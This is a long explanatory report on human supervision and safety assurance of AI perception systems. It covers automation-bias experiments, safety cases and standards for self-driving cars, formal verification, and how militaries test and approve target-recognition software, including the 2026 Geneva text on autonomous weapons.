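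Supervising drivers can also fail to prevent a crash when they are watching the road. In 2018 Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After half an hour, the car met a stationary car or a large bag and did not avoid it. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it, and many had expected the car to deal with it. Drivers also share some of the camera's weaknesses, such as difficulty seeing in low sun and darkness.

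### Operators who check a machine's targets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews had the final decision in both cases but trusted wrong signals from their radar systems, and Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts.

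Experiments give very different estimates of how often people follow a wrong suggestion. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

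When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 people in the second reversed 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting, and their participants were not soldiers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier trials, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%.

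Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the study's statistical model estimates rates of about 8% and 18%. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The totals suggest that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it probably overstates their distrust. Distrust can also cause deaths, and Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification.

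Training may explain part of the gap between the cadets and the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but the young members of the public made no such distinction. A little knowledge of AI may also increase automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew somewhat more showed automation bias.

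The larger gap, between these results and those of Holbrook and colleagues, probably has another cause. In the easier West Point trials, participants could check the advice against the visible features. In the drone task, the symbol was no longer visible, so they could check the robot's advice only against their memory. Participants in both studies gave their own answer before hearing the advice, so asking for a person's judgement first is not a sufficient safeguard. The person also needs evidence that they can check.

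Adding more people does not replace that evidence. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) had people watch for targets from a drone in virtual reality, in poor light and with cues from an AI, then combined their answers into team votes. When the cues were right, a majority vote of eight people was correct 99.0% of the time. When the cues were wrong, individuals averaged 43.5% and the vote of eight 42.6%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The wrong cue influenced the whole group, so it removed the advantage of voting, just as fog removes the advantage of using two sensors.

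Explanations from the machine can make human supervisors more likely to accept its errors. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five domain experts accepted a drone's false report of a person, and explanations increased this bias. To check a detector independently, supervisors need information from outside its image, the kind of information at issue in the Minab strike.

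Checking such evidence takes time. The launcher search described earlier produced 244 reports, of which 45 were correct. If a proper check takes five minutes per report, checking them all takes about 20 hours of analyst time. If a commander wants the list from one analyst in two hours, the analyst has about 30 seconds for each report.

Analysts' authority to stop an attack matters most when they run out of time to check the target. If attacks proceed unless someone objects, a busy analyst ends up approving whatever the detector proposes. Requiring a person to confirm each attack means that the same overload causes delays instead of wrong strikes. Analysts must also be able to refuse without proving the detector wrong, since a lack of good evidence is itself a reason to refuse.

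A force can measure how often its analysts catch errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes feeding operators deliberate mistakes and recording which ones they report, and gives a military command post as one example. If an analyst catches 54 of 60 planted errors, the measured miss rate is 10%, with a 95% upper bound of about 19%. At those rates, between 20 and 38 of the 199 false launcher reports in the search would reach the commander as confirmed targets.

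## Building the safety case for a road vehicle

A detector can find 99.9% of the pedestrians in its test images and still be unfit for the road. The score doesn't show whether those images resemble the roads where the car will drive, or whether the car will stop in time after detecting someone. Developers answer such questions in a safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments.

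The argument starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, for example that it is acceptably safe on certain roads. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the detector finds pedestrians early enough and that its training data covers the kinds of people it will encounter. The developer supports each of the smallest claims with evidence an assessor can check, such as a test log. One unsupported claim can undermine the claim about the whole vehicle, even if the evidence for the others is good.

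The claims hold only within the ODD, and even there the network may not have learned everything. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector made for Europe. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European signs, which the network may fail to recognise if they appear in only a few training images.

### What each standard covers

No single standard covers everything that can go wrong with a perception network, so developers combine several:

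| Document | Subject | Example of a problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error changes one of the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing has broken | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements, including their data | The training images contain too few children |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision | The case ignores people in wheelchairs |
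| AMLAS | A method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe | Nobody recorded why the developers chose this network |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means the driver can hardly prevent harm). The rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Lower totals are rated "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary good practice is enough.

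A higher level requires more demanding checks, but some of these are poorly suited to neural networks. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, point out that code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests do not work for them. Coverage tests measure how much of a program's code has been run during testing. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications, so processing a single image can run nearly all of it without showing whether the weights are any good.

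ISO 21448 fills part of this gap with its analysis of triggering conditions. It does not cover deliberate attacks, so a case built only on these two standards could leave out adversarial patterns. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. It requires developers to be able to trace each safety requirement to requirements on the data, and to approve a retrained network again before releasing it. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full international standard, and already lists it as due for revision.

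UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is a standard for safety cases. It lists hazards and common mistakes that a case must address, but sets no minimum performance level for a detector. It requires an independent assessment, and developers must track indicators after release that would reveal if a claim in the case was false.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a University of York guide by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a method with six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Together, the stages produce 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

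### A worked case for pedestrian braking

Manufacturers rarely publish safety cases, but researchers have published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) provides the complete safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component, along with the code and data. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

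When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A run-time monitor then compares the detected object with the training data, and the car brakes if the monitor accepts it. The argument runs as follows:

| Step | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The car brakes if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian | A risk workshop that identified missed pedestrians and needless braking |
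| Requirements | The detector's limits are strict enough | Formal inspection by reviewers from several organisations |
| Data | The images cover the ODD | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes |
| Training | The developers made sound choices | A development log |
| Verification | The detector meets its limits on new images | 208,884 images, tested by a company that had not developed the detector |
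| Deployment | The complete system brakes in time | 38 simulated scenarios, each repeated with small variations |

The workshop judged a missed pedestrian to be a highly controllable hazard because the driver can still brake. If engineers rate severity at 3, exposure at 4 and controllability at 1, the total is 8, or level B. In a driverless car, controllability becomes 3, which raises the total to 10, or level D, so a developer can't reuse this part of the safety case for a robotaxi.

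SMIRK's detector must find pedestrians within 80 metres in 93% of cases and raise false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss the pedestrian at most once. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it worked in their simulator, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. Hawkins's stop-sign requirements start from a tolerable number of misses, but they lack SMIRK's limit on repeated misses.

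**Data.** The simulator supplied eight virtual people. The team trained the detector on two men and a woman, and kept a child, a construction worker and a businesswoman for the final verification. This is a harder test than using new images of the people used in training, but three adults are a very small sample of people to train on. The simulator also contains only what someone has scripted, so the images included no dogs or postboxes.

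The stop-sign detector is meant for British roads, but its 52,000 real photographs come from Germany. The developers deleted German signs that Britain does not use, which satisfies the requirement that the data contain only British signs. The data still fails the requirement to include equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, because the regulations define far more signs than the dataset's 43 classes.

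The SMIRK team set the confidence threshold at 0.448 to keep false alarms at 0.1% on images held back from training. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses part of an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds objects well when they are like those in its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object.

**Verification.** The monitor brought false alarms within the limit but made the system miss many more pedestrians. These results are for objects within 80 metres:

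| Result | Detector alone | With the monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 (0.14% of pedestrians) | 2,972 (2.0%) | 7% |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% as written, 3% as tested |

The system exceeded the written limit on repeated misses, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met every requirement. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the test report compared the results with a limit of 3%.

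The extra misses also followed a pattern. All 2,762 involved pedestrians within 50 metres, and 92% involved adult men. The only adult man in the verification set was the construction worker. With the monitor switched on, the share of his images in which the system missed him rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. The design makes this worse because once the monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later frames show.

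**Deployment.** In the 25 basic scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK always began to brake at the first opportunity and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which had hardly slowed when it hit them. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. But even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real encounters, braking at the first opportunity in all 25 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%. The simulator also gave every pedestrian the same radar echo, which makes radar detection unrealistically easy.

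The safety argument is weakest in the step from the simulator to a real road. Borg and colleagues expect that the requirements would largely carry over to a real car, while the work on data and deployment would change most. They warn that nobody should install SMIRK in a real vehicle. Within the simulator, the weakest part is the monitor, which the team added as a safeguard but which causes most of the misses at close range.

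Work on a real safety case would continue after release. Hodge and colleagues argue that the car must keep checking the assumptions behind its safety case and log any violation. If a fleet's records showed that its monitor was rejecting road workers, for example, the developer would have to restrict or correct the system and revise the argument.

### What formal verification can prove

A test checks a network on one image at a time, whereas formal verification proves a property of its output for every image in a defined set. The set usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than ε in any pixel value. A successful proof shows that the network classifies all of these images the same way.

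One method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit computes z = 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then z must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The software calculates such ranges for every layer in turn. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is still above the threshold, the proof is complete. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the software often has to split the problem into many smaller cases, which takes time.

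The networks that researchers can verify are still much simpler than those in cars. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an object-detection task with a simplified YOLO network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each image has 8,112 colour values, compared with about 1.2 million in an image of 640 by 640. If a camera image 1,920 pixels wide were shrunk to a width of 52, a pedestrian 93 metres away would be less than one pixel high. The property to prove is that at least one box still reports the same object after any small change to the image, so a proof wouldn't show that the detector keeps every pedestrian in a crowd.

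Proofs are also harder to obtain than correct answers. Another set of tasks uses networks trained to be easy to verify, on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. The software could prove that the answer would stay correct under changes of up to two brightness levels out of 255 for 66.0% of the photographs, and it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on 6.6%. A similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were provably correct under changes of up to eight levels.

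Even a complete proof of this kind covers only images that are nearly identical to particular photographs. An image of a new pedestrian, or of the same one a step further on, differs too much to be covered. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that object detectors can be verified only for this local robustness, not for general correctness. A general proof would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a pedestrian, which nobody has. Aircraft collision-avoidance networks are easier to verify because they have only five inputs, all describing the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify what the network must do over whole ranges of input values.

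Verification can still contribute to a safety case. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins combines tests and formal methods to find how much haze the network tolerates. The chosen network maintains the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. An assessor can examine this limit once someone has converted it into metres of visibility.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that the standards prescribe a process and leave the important numbers to the developer. ISO accepts this in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, explaining that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. This is a reasonable defence, since a miss rate suitable for a traffic-jam system could be disastrous in a city taxi. But it means that compliance with a standard is weak evidence of how safe a car is.

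Requirements that developers set for themselves can also conflict. Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for software that judges whether a car is inside its ODD. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five answers a second, it would give 180,000 answers in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. Unless a run of wrong answers counts as one false classification, the second limit is 1,800 times as strict as the first.

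A more serious objection is that developers choose their own evidence and want the case to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers that led to the fire. The usual remedy is independent assessment. SMIRK had a separate verification team, but the mismatch between 1% and 3% still reached the published version. Publication at least lets outsiders find such errors, but companies have reasons to avoid it. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

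The third problem is that a component rated QM can still create a hazard, as Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show. Their example is the hands-off driving system that can engage on the wrong kind of road. Severity, exposure and controllability are each rated 2, for a total of 6, which gives QM. Under the ISO 26262 analysis, the error counts as irrelevant to safety because the driver remains responsible, even though the system has just indicated that the driver can let go of the wheel.

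ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for the same ratings, because harm is possible and the driver may not be able to prevent it. The existing standards therefore cover the hazard, provided that engineers don't stop at the QM rating. The example is constructed, so it isn't evidence of how often real teams make this mistake.

### What the law requires

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior approval. No federal rule requires a developer to submit a safety case before selling a car. The standards include tests of particular functions, such as pedestrian braking under a coming rule, but no general test of whether a self-driving system perceives its surroundings well enough. NHTSA can investigate cars already on the road and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some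 states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

European countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before anyone can sell it. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of its safety evidence, and tests. It originally limited sales to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. It is also one of the few rules with a numerical safety limit, an indicative one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h.

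On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management covering the system's whole life, show that their test methods are credible, and monitor their cars in use. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human, though "competent" is still open to interpretation. Together, these requirements are close to a legal duty to produce and maintain a safety case.

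The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties with different effects. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in a 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Each of them must bring the rules into its own law, so the vote did not end American self-certification.

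The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. A UN official told the news agency AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027. That date fits the 1958 agreement, under which a new regulation normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the member countries. WAM gave a much earlier date, about a month after adoption.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for that driving. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, which could deter a developer from leaving bad results out of a safety case. Much of the Act needs detailed regulations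 before it can operate, and the government has aimed to complete them in the second half of 2027.

China requires government approval before a manufacturer can sell a model. It approved its first Level 3 cars in December 2025, for limited use on specified roads. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is drafting compulsory national standards based on the UN text. They will add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and stricter rules on training users and telling them about a system's limits.

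## Testing and approving target recognition for military use

A state that builds a weapon also approves it, usually in secret, and no international body checks the result. In Europe, by contrast, an outside authority must approve a self-driving car before anyone can sell it.

### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy. States do not have to publish their reviews, and most do not.

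A lawyer reviewing an artillery shell can look up how widely shots scatter at each range, but no single table covers a detector's errors because they depend on the scene. The launcher detector described earlier was right in 98% of its reports on a balanced test set but in only 18% when it searched a wide area. A weapon that fired on every report in that search would hit more than four wrong vehicles for every launcher. The law prohibits weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective, so a reviewer would almost certainly have to reject that use, though the same weapon might pass for use in a desert without civilian traffic.

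A review of a detector therefore needs to state the conditions it covers, much like a car's operational design domain. For example, if a detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, at least nine in ten of the launchers it reports will be real only where there are at most five other vehicles for every launcher. The law does not specify whether nine in ten is enough.

Even if a detector has a low error rate, attackers must also follow the rule of precaution in Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target. If a second drone could view a suspicious lorry from another side within two minutes, the attacker may have to wait for it. Attackers must also cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is protected, and if a drone has lost its radio link, only its software can cancel the attack.

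According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots' as fears over AI weapons grow* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that autonomous weapons can distinguish a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or wants to surrender. She says these weapons do not understand contextual signals as people do. Testers can check part of this by filming a few hundred staged surrenders and counting how often the detector still reports a target, but such tests will not help where a wounded soldier and a sniper look alike.

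### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons and does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. Senior officials must review each weapon before development and again before troops receive it, unless it qualifies for an exemption.

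The 2023 version of the directive added a flowchart of decisions and a working group to oversee the process. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the changes made the procedure easier to follow without adding major new limits. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and more testing if machine learning changes how the weapon operates.

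How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends on how the Pentagon classifies it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, does not need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive does not define how narrow such a group must be. In its example, an operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, a tank could be 10 kilometres away, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. Although the operator chose the group, the detector has to distinguish tanks from everything else on the roads, with many more chances to raise a false alarm.

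In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's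 AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes current practice rather than the future systems described in the doctrine.

### Who tests American systems

American testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as practical. The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing in February 2025.

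The Pentagon's AI office divides testing into four parts: the model alone, the model inside the larger system, people using the system, and the whole in operations. Each can expose a problem that the others miss. A launcher detector may have excellent recall on stored images but lose it when engineers compress the network to fit on a drone. Even if recall holds up, analysts may approve the detector's false alarms. And if analysts do well on the test range, launchers may still be so much rarer in a real campaign than in the test that most of the detector's reports are wrong.

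In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office that approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports the results to Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

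The order did not remove the office's legal powers. A major programme still needs operational testing, and a report from the director, before full production. But with half the staff, the office can examine fewer tests closely, and testing target recognition takes specialist skills that it partly obtained from contractors. Cheap drones and software updates often fall outside the major programmes anyway, so the armed service that wants a system may also be the only one to test it.

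### Accrediting computer vision models

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US military, manages the development of Maven's computer vision. In September 2024 it began a pilot scheme to accredit models. NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's model development and test procedures. Its announcement sets no minimum accuracy.

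Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, connected the scheme to positive identification, which he said determines whether the United States is correct or may have to apologise for a mistake (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*).

By May 2026 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) was inviting companies to join a 90-day accreditation process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

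Examining procedures is worthwhile because it can expose flawed tests. An assessor who asked how the developers of a radar classifier had split their images would soon find the flaw behind the 99% scores on MSTAR, which is that the training and test images shared the same backgrounds. But sound procedures do not show that a model will recognise a particular launcher in a particular country. A ninety-day period also covers only one season, so tests in snow and summer foliage would have to rely partly on archived images. These are easy to find for common lorries but hard to find for a launcher that satellites have photographed only a few times.

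### The Army's trials with soldiers

The US Army calls its software "aided target recognition" because a soldier confirms the target. In October 2026 the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that the Army's C5ISR Center, a research centre for sensors and communications, had tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it for drone missions. The Army trains the models on images of targets from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged vehicles.

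The centre is combining the recognition software with another Army centre's program for coordinating groups of drones, ahead of a planned live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A group can view a vehicle from several sides, which may reveal a tank under netting. But if every drone uses the same network weights, they may all mistake the same tractor for a tank.

The Army has not published miss or false-alarm rates from the trial. Soldiers' feedback cannot replace them, because soldiers see every false box on the screen but cannot report a tank that both they and the software missed. Developers who rely on complaints will tend to raise the confidence threshold, which increases misses. To measure misses, testers have to place the vehicles themselves and record their positions. Yuma is also a desert, so success there would be weak evidence that the software works in a European forest.

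### Britain and NATO

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers carry out the reviews required by Article 36. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence also issued a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It requires project teams to assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life, names senior officers responsible for AI, and requires more senior approval for riskier projects.

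The American directive sorts weapons by how much they do without an operator, whereas JSP 936 covers all AI in the Ministry of Defence. Software that only proposes targets to an analyst may not need the strictest American review, but in Britain it still needs a risk assessment. The British approach seems the better starting point, since an analyst who trusts wrong advice can cause the same mistaken strike as an autonomous weapon. British defence projects also have to produce safety cases, as many car developers do. But JSP 936 lets each project set its own acceptable error rate, and the Nimrod disaster showed that the ministry can badly misjudge its own safety case.

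In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability. Under that principle, a system should have a well-defined use and be tested for it throughout its life. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each country decides what counts as adequate testing. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven, which its members now share, but they have no common standard for testing it.

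### Why the testing is harder than for cars

An enemy can study a target detector that has passed its tests and repaint trucks to evade it, whereas the fog that a self-driving car is tested in does not adapt to the car. Military test results therefore lose value over time, and a better detector gives the enemy more reason to look for a way around it.

Military testers also have far fewer examples of the objects that matter most, perhaps a single captured launcher. Secrecy makes the shortage worse. American regulators publish crash investigations that rival carmakers can learn from, but armed forces classify their results because an enemy could use a list of a detector's failures to hide from it. The public knows about the Air Force program that was accurate about 25% of the time only because a general mentioned it in a speech.

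Retraining causes the most awkward problem, because if approval takes longer than the enemy takes to change its camouflage, troops receive a detector trained on patterns no longer in use. In a hypothetical case, the enemy changes the camouflage on its trucks every 45 days, and an army needs 5 days after a change to collect images and retrain its detector. If approval takes another 90 days, the new weights reach the drones on day 95, after the camouflage has changed twice more. If a shorter test takes 5 days, the weights arrive on day 10 and stay current for the remaining 35 days.

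A shorter test has to concentrate on what retraining may have broken. Suppose the new version finds 50 striped trucks that the old one missed, but misses 6 launchers under netting that the old one found. Total recall rises, but the army is worse off if it most needs to find launchers. Testers should compare the versions class by class, on images that the developers have never seen. If the developers see the results and retrain against the same images month after month, those images gradually become training data.

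One possible compromise is to approve the retraining procedure in advance, along with limits on what it may change. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical devices that use AI. For a weapon, the approval might let engineers add images of new camouflage for existing target types, while a new target type or a new sensor would need a full review.

### Field it quickly or test it first

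Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's procedures cannot keep up with changes in how wars are fought when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo he issued in November to reform the lengthy process for approving counter-drone weapons.

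The argument is most convincing for air defence. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a week at a base, and a new detector would let the base's guns prevent half of those deaths. Over a 13-week approval process, 13 soldiers would die whom the detector would have saved. A false alarm mostly wastes ammunition if no friendly aircraft are nearby. Soldiers without the detector also make mistakes, so a tester who compares it only with perfection will hold back a detector that would have helped.

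The case looks different for a drone that strikes vehicles on roads. Suppose its developers believe that 1% of its strikes hit the wrong vehicle, but the true figure is 10%. If the army uses it without testing for 13 weeks, at 50 strikes a week, it will hit the wrong vehicle about 65 times instead of the 6 or 7 the developers would expect. Many of the people killed would be civilians, who had no say in the risk and gain nothing from the drone's earlier use.

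Data from the field adds images of new camouflage and damaged vehicles, which no test range can supply, and supporters of faster approval argue that this improves the models. But field data is a poor way to find errors. A drone that hits a van destroys its own camera, so unless someone films or reaches the wreck, the army won't learn whether the van carried civilians. If engineers label every strike as a success, retraining on those labels teaches the detector to repeat its mistakes.

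Independent testers matter because developers choose tests that their system can pass, often without meaning to, and a commander waiting for a weapon has little reason to object. Testing before use need not take years. Within days, a drone could film the about 6,000 ordinary vehicles needed for the false-alarm test described earlier. An army in a hurry could run that test before the first strike and leave the test for missed targets until later.

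### The 2026 Geneva text

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On the night of 4–5 September 2026, they agreed on a text. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is non-binding and the convention has 128 member states.

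The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. The wording in earlier drafts was "human judgment and control". In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that the older wording suggested continuous human control of a weapon while it operates. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, but said that people must control its effects in each attack, which means being able to anticipate and limit them.

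Anticipating a detector's effects requires knowing how often it errs, and the final text is weaker on this than the draft. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that the July draft required testing in realistic and variable environments, and required the functions that identify and select targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and attributes this to changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, still mentions a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood". That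 phrase could be read as implying a duty to test, though a government that preferred not to test could interpret it more loosely.

An earlier draft had also restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, but that restriction was gone by July. The ICRC wanted it restored, and gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its route. Like the barracks that became a school, the bus looks the same in both roles.

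The definition of an autonomous weapon is stricter in one respect than the Pentagon's practice. Before the text was final, the chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but US forces can treat it as semi-autonomous because its operators approve each target, according to Just Security. Under the chair's reading, it would probably count as autonomous. The chair also said that attackers who identify a particular formation have chosen the target themselves, but if they specify only a class, such as tanks, and the software picks the individual objects, the software is selecting the targets.

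Turkey stated that the text creates no new obligations and that each state should conduct legal reviews under its existing duties. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it.

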